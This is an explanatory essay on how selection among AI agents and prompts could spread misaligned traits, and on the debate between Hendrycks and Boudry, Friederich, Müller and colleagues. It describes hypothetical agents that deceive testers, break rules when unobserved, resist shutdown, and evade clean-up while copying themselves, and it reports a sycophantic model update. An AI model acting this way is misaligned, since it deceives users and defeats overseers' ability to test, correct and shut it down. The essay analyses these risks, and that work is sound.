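# Selection pressure among AI agents and the risk of misaligned behaviour

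## What selection is and how it can act on AI systems

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions towards a task over many steps. Most current agents consist of a language model plus written instructions, a memory and tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code. Developers and businesses make agents in large numbers, alter them, copy the ones that do well and drop the rest. Some variants therefore stay or multiply more than others, and their traits become more common. This process is called selection, and it changes the population of agents even if no single agent changes.

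Some AI safety researchers worry that selection could make AI agents misaligned, meaning that they behave in ways their makers or users did not intend. A population under selection shifts towards whatever traits get agents copied, and those may not be the traits their makers wanted. Most work on misalignment looks at one model and how its developers trained it, but selection can make a population misaligned even if nobody trains an agent to misbehave and no agent plans to.

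*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which twenty agents sold answers to arithmetic questions. The agents all ran on the same language model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions in ordinary language that a model receives before each task. One prompt might ask for careful working and another for a quick reply. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new one whose prompt was an altered copy of a profitable agent's prompt. Two payment rules produced very different populations, though no agent ever learned which rule applied.

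### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ (variation), different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population will evolve.

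Fitness here means only how many copies or descendants a variant leaves compared with the others, regardless of its quality or usefulness. Suppose prompt A makes up 1% of a large population, and in each round operators make 1.1 copies of A for every copy of its rival, prompt B. After t rounds, the ratio of A to B is the starting ratio times 1.1^t, so A passes half the population at about round 49 and 99% before round 100. A's honesty, accuracy and safety matter to this outcome only as far as they affect the number of copies. A selection pressure is any feature of the surroundings that gives one variant better odds of survival or copying than another.

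Lewontin's principles do not specify how traits are inherited. Lewontin noted that a population would evolve whether offspring got their traits through genes or culture. Selection does not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster.

Selection does not require anything to want to survive. In one of Lewontin's examples, Spiegelman and colleagues used an enzyme to copy strands of RNA in a test tube. Copying errors produced mutants, one of which resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the original strand doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0 minutes. If they started in equal numbers with unlimited raw material, there would be roughly 40,000 mutants for every original after an hour. Without the chemical, both strands doubled every minute, so the ratio between them would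 not have changed. Fitness therefore depends on the surroundings as much as on the variant.

Heredity in AI agents can work through model weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), instructions, memory files or training data. For selection to build up a trend, altered copies of a successful agent must tend to succeed too. If every rewrite scrambled a prompt completely, bankruptcy would still remove unprofitable agents, but their replacements would inherit nothing from the successful ones.

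### Where AI systems meet the conditions

There are at least four places where this happens today, and Lewontin's conditions fit some of them better than others.

| Channel | What varies | What later agents inherit | Who or what selects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firms release and retire models | Model versions and candidate updates | Weights, training data and design choices that developers carry over | The firm, going by tests, user ratings, usage and cost |
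| Operators copy instructions that work | System prompts, tools and surrounding software | The text or code, usually with edits | The operator, going by profit or results |
| Agents rewrite their own memory or instructions | Stored strategies, notes and tools | Whatever is still in the files when the next task begins | The agent, going by feedback on its results |
| Programs evolve prompts or code | Texts or programs that a language model writes | The text or source code | A scoring rule that people wrote |

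Selection fits firms and their models most loosely. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT around the release of GPT-5, then restored it after some paying users said that they preferred its conversational style and warmth. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire the model, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Users protested, in part because the newer model seemed cold, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*. OpenAI said that their feedback had already directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so the trait they liked had at least partly carried over to later models. This is a loose form of heredity, because developers saw which trait users chose and tried to build it into the successors, with human judgement involved at every step.

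Retirement is also less final than death. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a running list, gives June 2026 as the retirement date of Claude Sonnet 4 and records a notice of retirement for Claude Opus 4.5 on November 23, 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes such retirements to the cost and complexity of keeping old models publicly available. The company has also committed to preserving the weights, so a retired model, though it stops spreading, could be brought back.

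Operators who copy instructions come much closer to meeting Lewontin's conditions. A business that runs several agents can try different prompts, drop those that perform badly and reuse those that perform well. Copying text takes almost no effort, and every edit adds variation. Pilgrim and colleagues meant the replacement rule in their market to represent this practice. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models it more abstractly, with successful behaviour spreading by copying, unsuccessful behaviour disappearing, and each policy measured by the long-run growth of the population that follows it. Neither measures how many real operators work this way, but many probably do, since trying variants and keeping what works is an ordinary way to run a business.

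An agent can also choose what to keep and discard in its own files. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) describes a simulated stock market in which language-model traders keep a library of strategies and update it by reflecting on their trades. In another system, four cooperating agents maintain a memory of strategies and reweight it according to simulated and real trading rewards. In software work, Live-SWE-Agent, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), similarly rewrites its own tools while fixing code.

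Whether this counts as selection depends on how the agent stores and revises its strategies. If many stored strategies compete, and the agent reuses and extends the profitable ones, then the strategies meet Lewontin's conditions. An agent that revises a single set of instructions after each failure is doing something closer to learning. Pilgrim and colleagues make a similar distinction. They discuss an experiment in which bidding agents rewrote their own instructions, and they class this as an individual process, separate from selection in a population.

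The clearest cases are programs whose authors set out to breed prompts or code. An early one came from Google DeepMind, where Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, evolved a population of task-prompts, pieces of text that go before a question to help a model answer it. The program draws two members of the population, compares their scores on random batches of 100 training questions, and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. A language model does the mutating. In the basic case it receives a mutation-prompt M, such as "Make a variant of the prompt", joined to the task-prompt P, and returns a new task-prompt:

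P′ = LLM(M + P)

The mutation-prompts change too, under a further instruction H:

M′ = LLM(H + M)

The system copies each mutation-prompt along with its task-prompts, so a way of making variants spreads when the variants score well. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the system produced the one-word prompt "SOLUTION". The model scored 83.9% with it, against 80.2% with a rival method's best prompt, which told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step. Few engineers would have thought of the one-word prompt, and its score doesn't show why it works.

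The same scheme can evolve whole programs. OpenEvolve is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving code. As *Learning to Solve and Optimize by Evolving Code* (2026) explains, one component builds a prompt from earlier programs and their scores, a set of language models writes new programs or edits, and evaluators score the results. A database then sorts the programs into a grid by features such as complexity and correctness, which helps to keep them varied.

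The evolving program can also be the agent itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) began with one simple coding agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stayed frozen. In each of 80 iterations, the system chose a parent from an archive of earlier agents, with better odds for agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent read its test logs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The resulting agent then took a coding test and entered the archive only if it ran and could still edit code.

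The best score on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, rose from 20% to 50%. The model's weights never changed, so agents inherited traits only through code. Later agents, for instance, had finer control over file edits and made several attempts at each problem. These features still helped when the researchers switched to a different model: with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in the agents, but warned that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, the loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations.

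In that system, people wrote the procedure that sets what a parent tries to improve, and agents could not change it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure part of the program that agents can edit, so agents inherit changes to how they make new agents. The evolved agents acquired persistent memory and records of their own performance. A procedure that had evolved on paper review and robotics tasks was also good at producing agents that grade Olympiad-level mathematics. People still fixed the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. The researchers report only preliminary attempts to let the system improve that rule.

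In most of these channels, people still set the selection criterion. The channels are therefore closer to what evolutionary biologists have called the breeder scenario, where humans control which systems get copied, than to the ecosystem scenario, where AI systems copy themselves and survive or fail without human control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want risk assessors to ask whether the system around a model contains a working evolutionary loop. This is roughly Lewontin's test, and it applies in either scenario.

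### Reward training, scheming and drift

Selection differs from training a single model by reward, though the two are easily confused. In reward training, a developer has the model write responses, rates them, and adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated responses more likely. This changes one model and doesn't require copying or discarding any.

Both processes were involved when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI describes how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, developers had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company then had to decide whether to launch the update. Some expert testers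 felt that the new version was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test (a trial that compares versions on real users) seemed to like it. The company began to roll the update back three days after the release.

The distinction matters for fixing the problem. A better reward signal changes what training produces. OpenAI also promised to treat personality and other behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and that changes which candidate models are released.

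An agent is scheming when it has a goal of its own and acts strategically, often in secret, to reach it. Selection can change a population of agents even when none of them is scheming. In the arithmetic market, the agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so none of them could have adjusted its conduct to earn more. Examining every agent for hidden motives would have revealed nothing, yet the population still shifted. But if scheming agents pass tests that other agents fail, selection will make scheming more common.

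Random drift is harder to rule out because, like selection, it changes a population without a plan. Some family lines die out and others spread through luck alone. To measure this effect, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral control, with copying and alteration but no selection. Each round they replaced two of the twenty agents, chosen at random, with altered copies of other randomly chosen agents. After 25 rounds an average of 6.7 founding lines remained, and the largest made up 32% of the population. Someone who saw only the final population might well conclude that selection had favoured the surviving prompts.

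Rewriting can also push a population in one direction. If the language model that alters the prompts tends to make them longer and more careful, they will change in that way even without selection. A change is good evidence of selection only when it goes beyond what drift and biased rewriting would produce on their own.

### The risks that Hammond and colleagues describe

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list selection pressures among seven factors that can make groups of AI agents fail. They warn that some aspects of training, and of selection by the people who deploy and use agents, can lead to undesirable behaviour. The Cooperative AI Foundation's February 2025 announcement of the work, *New Report*, names the routes as "competition, iterative deployment, and continual learning". Under competition, an agent's survival depends on how it performs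 against others. Iterative deployment means repeatedly releasing a system, watching how it performs, and replacing the model or its prompt. Continual learning means that agents keep changing after release, so variants can arise that no developer has tested.

Hammond and colleagues use "selection pressure" in a broader sense than the one defined earlier. They include gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights in training, and call it the most salient pressure on today's most powerful systems. But they compare gradient descent to the development of a single organism, and compare evolution to the choices developers, consumers and regulators make about which models to use, ban or copy. They also distinguish selection pressure from competitive pressure, which can exist where nothing adapts.

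They divide the possible results into undesirable dispositions and undesirable capabilities. A disposition is something like a character trait, and it can be largely independent of the goal a user assigns. A capability is something the agent can do. The two are not fully separate, since an agent might become deceptive only after it gains the ability to deceive reliably.

Competition may produce some bad dispositions. Human evolution plausibly favoured vengefulness, aggression, dishonesty and spite towards outsiders, and Hammond and colleagues think the same could happen to AI systems if developers select them on relative performance. If only the higher scorer of two agents survives, taking ten points off its rival helps an agent exactly as much as gaining ten points. If each agent instead had to reach a fixed score, sabotage would not help it.

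Models may pick up other dispositions from human text and ratings, such as the assumption that one side's gain in a negotiation must be the other's loss, or a self-serving sense of what is fair. On the narrower definition, this has more to do with the variation available to selection than with selection itself. The connection to selection is closer where people choose between agents, because human preferences then become the criterion. Hammond and colleagues mention that these preferences may reinforce sycophancy.

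Undesirable capabilities can arise when agents adapt to one another. Each agent exploits the others' weaknesses and the others correct them, so the contest keeps getting harder without a designer setting new challenges. Developers have benefited from this process, as when self-play helped make AlphaGo superhuman at Go, but its results are hard to predict. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, agents learned to use tools and coordinate in sophisticated ways, and in another experiment an agent learned to manipulate others over a shared communication channel. These agents learned during training, so the examples support the claim about selection among deployed agents mostly by analogy.

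Vallinder and Hughes ran a more directly relevant experiment, which Hammond and colleagues present as a case study. Populations of language-model agents played a cooperation game over several generations, and new agents could inherit successful strategies. Claude agents stayed highly cooperative, GPT-4 agents became less so, and Gemini agents cooperated least and most erratically. The same selection rule evidently does not affect every model in the same way. However, the experiment had no neutral control, and Pilgrim and colleagues point out that a bias in how the models rewrote their strategies might explain some of the change.

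How fast any of this happens depends on the intensity of selection, meaning how quickly users and developers take up successful variants and drop the others. Hammond and colleagues expect AI to escape the limits on biological evolution, because developers can rewrite and recombine software almost at will and agents can pass on vast amounts of information. They see this as an advantage for research, since theories of selection may be faster to test on AI than on living things. In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation said that most of the dynamics in their report had not yet emerged. Hammond and colleagues also listed as an open question whether rewarding agents for relative performance makes them more prone to conflict than rewarding them for absolute performance.

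## The argument that selection will make AI selfish, and the reply that AI is domesticated

Hammond and colleagues list selection as one of seven risk factors. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) made the stronger claim that natural selection will probably shape the AI agents that become most influential, and will tend to make them selfish. Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety and wrote the paper for a general audience. His main critics accept that AI systems can evolve, but doubt that evolution under human direction would make them selfish, since breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient.

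### Hendrycks's premises

Hendrycks's argument rests on three premises:

- Competition between firms and between states pushes people to hand decisions to AI agents and to supervise them less, so human intentions have less influence on which agents spread.
- AI agents meet Lewontin's conditions, so selection acts on them.
- Selection of this kind favours selfish traits over altruistic ones.

If all three are true, the most influential agents will tend to be selfish. Some developers may build altruistic agents, but Hendrycks expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them.

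He illustrates the premise about competition with an imagined company. At first its staff closely check the work of an AI agent that handles advertising. After months without a correction they stop, because checking costs money. Later they replace their detailed instructions with an open-ended one, and give the agent a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Rivals that keep a person in every decision are slower and pay more, so they either fall behind or give their agents the same freedom. If AI agents then design their successors, people lose influence over the next generation as well.

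The evidence for this premise comes from the history of AI. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, which made it stronger and much harder to understand. Language models then acquired abilities their developers had not anticipated. Each time, developers gave up some transparency for performance, and Hendrycks expects competition to keep pushing them that way. These examples are fair evidence that developers will accept less control for better results, but they don't show that AI systems have become more selfish.

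Hendrycks applies Lewontin's conditions loosely. He counts a model trained from scratch as inheriting from an earlier model if developers reuse the earlier model's data or architecture. He also expects AI generations to be very short, so changes that take a species thousands of years might take AI systems a year.

To support the premise about selfish traits, Hendrycks compares two agents. One has the instruction "don't break the law", and the other has "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent may obey the law nearly all the time, but when breaking it would be profitable and nobody would notice, it has an option the first agent lacks. If it judges the risks well, it will do at least as well as the first agent and sometimes better, and operators who copy the more profitable agent will spread the weaker constraint. Similarly, an agent that is awkward to switch off will tend to outlast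 one that is easy to, and an agent that only seems useful may win as many users as one that is useful.

Hendrycks cites the Price equation, a general description of how traits change in a population, to show that this reasoning is not confined to biology. In its simplest form, where copies have exactly the same trait as the original, it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the amount of some trait in each agent, w is the number of copies the agent leaves, and a bar marks an average. The trait becomes more common if agents with more of it leave more copies. Suppose half of the agents are selfish. If they leave 1.2 copies each and the others leave 1.0, the selfish share rises from 50% to about 55% in one round. If operators notice the selfishness and cut those agents to 0.8 copies, the share falls to about 44%. The equation describes both cases, so Hendrycks needs a separate reason to think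 that selfish agents will leave more copies. Most of the debate is about whether he has one.

### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an organism or agent to propagate its own information, often at the expense of others. For an AI agent, that information might be its weights, code or instructions. Altruism is the opposite, helping others to propagate at a cost to oneself. Neither requires intention. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which by one estimate accounts for a quarter of cub deaths. The habit can spread without the lions understanding inheritance, because a mother who loses her cubs is ready to mate sooner.

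This definition is broad. Hendrycks says that when an AI automates a task and leaves a person jobless, this is often selfish behaviour without any intent. By that standard many successful products are selfish, and it is almost true by definition that selection favours selfishness, since selection favours whatever spreads. But Hendrycks also makes the much stronger claim that selfish agents will have no motivation to cooperate with humans. An agent could spread widely because it serves people well. To support the stronger claim, Hendrycks has to show that serving people badly, or deceiving them, often spreads an agent faster. The examples of lawbreaking and shutdown are meant to show this, and how far they succeed depends on how closely people are watching.

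Biologists sometimes call genes selfish, meaning only that genes persist by getting themselves copied. In this sense, one could say that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate breeders by producing floppy ears. In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich think this description is not strictly wrong but adds nothing, because the breeders' taste already explains the ears. It certainly doesn't imply that the spaniel is selfish in the ordinary sense.

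Selection can also do harm without making agents selfish. In one of their markets, Pilgrim and colleagues charged agents for every unit of text they wrote but did not penalise wrong answers. The agents that came to fill this market were cheap and mostly wrong. Pilgrim and colleagues say that this resembles selfish behaviour as Hendrycks describes it, although no agent was pursuing its own interest. Among the works that warn of AI evolving in uncontrolled ways, they also cite a 2026 article in *Philosophy of Science* by Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao, *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*. As its title indicates, one can take the danger seriously without attributing it to selfishness.

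### Why altruism might not extend to humans

Evolution has also produced altruism. Vampire bats feed hungry members of their group, and sterile worker ants spend their lives serving a colony. Hendrycks reviews the main explanations for such behaviour and argues that none of them would protect humans from AI.

One explanation is reciprocity, in which an animal helps another because the other will return the favour or because a good reputation brings help from third parties. This works only while both sides have something to offer. Hendrycks thinks that AI systems far more capable than people would gain little by cooperating with them, much as people gain little by cooperating with ravens. His argument is about the future, since people still supply the chips, electricity and money that AI systems run on.

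Kin selection is the tendency to favour relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. Biologists summarise it in Hamilton's rule, under which selection favours an act of help if

r × b > c

where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Between an AI agent and a human, r is practically zero, and no realistic benefit would be large enough. Between two copies of one agent it is close to one. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) If kin selection operated among AI agents at all, it would make them favour one another over people.

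Group selection can favour altruism when groups of cooperators outperform other groups. Hendrycks replies that groups of only AI agents would outperform groups that included humans, unless the humans contributed something. He adds that group selection often worsens relations between groups, as in chimpanzees, which help members of their own troop and attack others. *AI and Evolution*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Hendrycks may underrate group selection, since altruists can prosper if they can recognise one another and keep egoists out. This is a good reason to expect some AI agents to cooperate with one another, but their cooperation would help humans only if altruistic agents counted humans as members of their group, or if including humans made a group more successful.

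Hendrycks also considers the hope that more intelligent agents would be more moral. Relying on this requires believing that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that AI systems would act on them. If each belief independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only 51%. Hendrycks points out that an AI that accepted utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total wellbeing, might conclude that digital minds use resources more efficiently than people do.

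Hendrycks concludes that an AI population left to itself would be unlikely to evolve altruism towards humans. A population of pure altruists would not be evolutionarily stable either, because a few selfish newcomers could exploit the altruists and multiply. This seems broadly right for agents that nobody is choosing between. But dogs' gentleness doesn't depend on kinship with people or on any of the other mechanisms Hendrycks considers, because breeders selected for it directly. Hendrycks's argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that competition will weaken human choice.

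### Selection by breeders

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but they regard those conditions as a bare minimum. They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whose 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Each dimension is a feature that populations have to different degrees, such as how accurately they copy traits, or how much an individual's success depends on its own characteristics rather than on accident. A population that scores high on every dimension is a paradigm case of Darwinian evolution, while others are marginal. Growing empires, for example, compete and differ in success but don't clearly reproduce.

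Boudry and Friederich place AI development well away from the paradigm cases:

| Feature | Paradigm Darwinian evolution | AI development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New variants | Mostly small, undirected mutations and recombinations | Often deliberate changes, including large redesigns |
| Inheritance | From a small number of parents | From many sources, as firms borrow from one another |
| Selection | Blind differences in survival and reproduction | People choose with some idea of what they want |

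They think the most important of these differences is how selection works. A cold winter kills thin-coated animals regardless of the later consequences, but a breeder can look ahead and reject an animal that does well today if its temperament will cause trouble later. Even if all the variation were random, a selector with foresight could completely change which traits spread.

Boudry and Friederich's main example is dogs. Breeders selected many kinds of dog for meekness, low aggression and obedience, and if a dog attacked humans, people often killed it or kept it from breeding. This process fully satisfies Lewontin's conditions, yet it favoured roughly the opposite of selfishness. AI developers likewise decide which models to train, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself with variations. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to try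 to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or a desire for dominance, which would put those traits at a disadvantage.

In this reply, "domesticated" means that people control reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Domesticated animals can also be dangerous, because the outcome depends on what the breeders want. People bred some dogs for fighting, and an army could breed AI systems for lethality while fully controlling which ones it copied.

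Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. He adopts Lewontin's broad definition to show that selection applies to AI, but bases his predictions on selfish animals that evolved without breeders. Hendrycks writes in an appendix that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference is irrelevant to Lewontin's conditions, but say it is decisive for which traits evolve. I think the criticism is correct, in that lions and liver flukes are poor evidence about a population with a breeder.

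 Hendrycks can still answer that competition will weaken the breeders, which would bring AI closer to the wild case.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels drew a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* (*PNAS*, April 2026). Their paper is the source of the breeder scenario, in which humans control copying, and the ecosystem scenario, in which they don't. They fear that AI could bring about a new major transition in evolution. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years. The abstract of *Evolvable AI*, reprinted in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, lists self-deploying agents and evolutionary search for prompts among the developments pushing AI towards open-ended evolution.

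Boudry replied in a *PNAS* commentary, *Domesticated, Not Feral*, in July 2026. The longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, equates the breeder scenario with domestication and the ecosystem scenario with going feral. The two sides disagree about how close current systems are to the ecosystem scenario. Tierra was an early example of an ecosystem, in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time without human oversight. Parasites evolved in this closed environment, and then parasites of the parasites. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, is edging towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry disagrees because people wrote the coding tests that decide which agents have offspring. Boudry is right about this system on the definitions that both sides use.

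### Whether markets leave the breeders in charge

Boudry and Friederich answer the premise about competition with two historical examples. Airlines compete hard for passengers, yet flying has become much safer, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest energy sources, measured by deaths per unit of energy, although critics predicted that competition would erode its safety standards.

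These examples show that competition doesn't always make a technology more dangerous, but they are weaker as a forecast for AI. Passengers who choose a careless airline may die, so they have a strong reason to care about safety, whereas a company that chooses a deceptive AI sales agent may profit while its customers bear the loss. Nuclear accidents also harm outsiders, but nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant.

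Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI differs on this last point, because it has so many uses that regulators may be unable to list the ways it could fail. But they argue that wide use also brings many kinds of testing and regulation, all carried out by people with some foresight, and they see no reason why this mixture should favour selfishness. That may well be true where people test for deceit or power-seeking, but the argument doesn't rule out harmful traits spreading where buyers consider only price and results.

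Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that control over AI is not centralised. When developers publish a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify it, and many users, hobbyists and competitors then influence which versions spread. In a passage Boudry quotes, they say this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A firm may select for docility, while a platform that later uses its model may select for engagement or for the ability to get past filters.

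Boudry replies that selection by many separate people still counts as breeding. Thousands of people produced medieval crops and dog breeds without a central plan, often without intending to change them. Dogs evolved in many directions because breeders wanted different things, and Boudry thinks a similar variety among AI users would make one selfish type less likely to take over.

This works only as long as the breeders want different things. If thousands of operators all keep whichever agent earns the most, their decisions amount to a single selection pressure. Boudry and Friederich recall that Darwin placed "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed merely by favouring certain animals, between deliberate breeding and natural selection. An operator who copies profitable prompts without reading them is doing something similar. In the market that charged for text, the experimenters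 set the payment rule and controlled all the copying, but nobody deliberately chose inaccurate agents.

Discussing the harm that bad actors might do, Boudry compares AI that people select for engagement with cigarettes that tobacco companies designed to be addictive. The harm is real, but it comes from people seeking profit, not from blind evolution. This settles who is to blame, but it doesn't make the harmful trait less likely to spread, and someone worried about misaligned agents has reason to care about that even if the process isn't blind.

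The sycophantic GPT-4o update fits both accounts. OpenAI chose to release it and then to withdraw it, so despite competition the company was plainly still in control, as a breeder is. But one of its measures, the approval of trial users, favoured a trait that it did not want. This is a weaker result than Hendrycks predicts, and much easier to defend.

### Whether breeders can control what they cannot see

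Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object to the comparison with domesticated animals because AI developers select for cognitive capacity, and a more capable system may be better at deceiving people and escaping control. Farmers selected for things like milk and fur, which had no effect on their ability to control the herd. A diagram in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, shows control holding steady in animal breeding and eroding in AI.

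The contrast is too simple. Dog breeders did select for obedience, which directly affects control, and the same announcement says that thousands of years of breeding made domestic animals more controllable. AI developers also select for both obedience and ability. The important question is which pressure is stronger when the two conflict, and the comparison with dogs can't answer it, because nobody was trying to make dogs more intelligent than their owners.

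Boudry offers chess computers as a counterexample. Programmers have improved them for decades, and they now play far better than any grandmaster without having become harder to control. He argues that a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But a chess program can only choose moves. Boudry and Friederich themselves describe its goal as narrow and short-sighted, and say it has no idea of what it is or how it affects the world. They expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that do understand their own situation, because such systems will be more powerful. Chess programs are weak evidence about how easy those systems will be to control.

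In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry shifted the argument to testing. They write that as AI systems become more complex, evaluation will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that testers will judge a system by its behaviour because they can't fully understand its internal workings. Such tests are bad at finding rare but catastrophic failures.

A breeder who keeps the agents with the best test results has almost no influence over failures that are too rare to appear in testing. Suppose an agent fails disastrously once in a million tasks. It has a 99% chance of completing 10,000 test tasks without such a failure. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million tasks with no disastrous failures, and those tasks would have to resemble the ones the agent will meet in use. If operators ran copies of the agent on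 a billion tasks, they should expect about a thousand disasters.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that testers will probably see only outward behaviour, and that this carries some risk. But he says breeders were always in this position, since for thousands of years they chose among dogs without knowing anything about genes or embryos. As an example of the risk, his paper with Friederich cites the poisonous potatoes that breeders sometimes produced because a dormant gene had become active again.

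Breeders could recover from such mistakes, because growers can abandon a poisonous potato variety after it harms the people who eat it. Trial and error works well when each error is small, visible and reversible. An AI agent may run in many copies at once, so a hidden fault can appear in all of them before anyone responds to the first case. The history of breeding therefore supports Boudry's claim that people can control reproduction without understanding what they breed, but it offers less support for the idea that such control is enough when a single failure could do great harm.

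Deception is a harder problem still, because a deceptive agent could change its behaviour to suit the test. Boudry and Friederich consider an agent that works out what its breeders want and hides its selfish motives. They reply that this scenario assumes the agent is already selfish, so it can't explain how selection made the agent selfish. For a Darwinian explanation to work, deceptiveness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no convincing reason to expect that.

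The charge of circularity is fair when applied to the origin of selfishness. It is weaker against the claim that selection would preserve deception that arose some other way, such as in training. Suppose one candidate model in a hundred conceals a fault and passes a test that removes half of the others. Deceptive models then make up about 2% of the survivors, up from 1%. This can happen without a long history of gradual change, as long as deceptive models pass the test more often than the others.

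Boudry doubts that current language models deceive anyone in the relevant sense. He thinks they produce deceptive text because they learned from human writing, much as they will declare undying love in a romantic story. A moth with false eyes on its wings doesn't intend to deceive either, but its genes spread when the eyes fool predators. Boudry says nothing about a deployed model's future depends on whether it deceives people successfully. He adds that developers respond to apparent deception by retraining the model, and that models have been scoring better on alignment tests.

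The claim that nothing depends on successful deception is too strong. Firms consider user ratings, tests and usage when they decide which models to release, keep or build on, so a model that convinces people it is better than it is can have more influence on later models, though the link is loose. Müller and colleagues are also less concerned with where deception comes from than with what it makes possible. In their reply, they argue that deception, combined with the ability to act, gives AI systems leverage over people, which the systems could use to gain further abilities, including copying themselves with variations.

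### If AI systems went feral

All these authors agree that AI systems copying themselves without supervision would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for that case, and expect that if AI systems competed for computing power, money and survival over many generations, the result would be agents that seek dominance and resist being switched off.

Such systems would not need to be especially intelligent. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects despite being extremely simple. Efforts to remove self-copying systems could also make the survivors harder to remove, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose one copy in 10,000 can hide from a clean-up program, and each clean-up deletes 99% of ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones. The ratio of hidden to ordinary copies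 then rises fiftyfold each time. After three clean-ups, more than 90% of the survivors would be hidden ones, even if nobody had designed them to spread. Only a clean-up that removed every copy would avoid this.

Müller and colleagues point out that models have already copied themselves in tests. They say that this ability did not evolve, but that it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. Copying without variation would still not meet Lewontin's conditions.

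Boudry thinks that some AI systems will probably go feral at some point, by accident or through malice. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently and well-behaved AI systems help to hunt down the feral ones. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He allows one exception, that humans drove many large animals to extinction, and attributes it to the gap in intelligence between humans and those animals. Feral AI, however, would face domesticated AI as well as people. This is reassuring only if the domesticated systems are about as capable as the feral ones and remain under control, which Müller and colleagues doubt.

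Boudry and Friederich also argue that very advanced AI systems would direct their own evolution instead of being shaped by blind selection. They may be right, but this is a point about how to classify the process, since people would have lost control of it either way.

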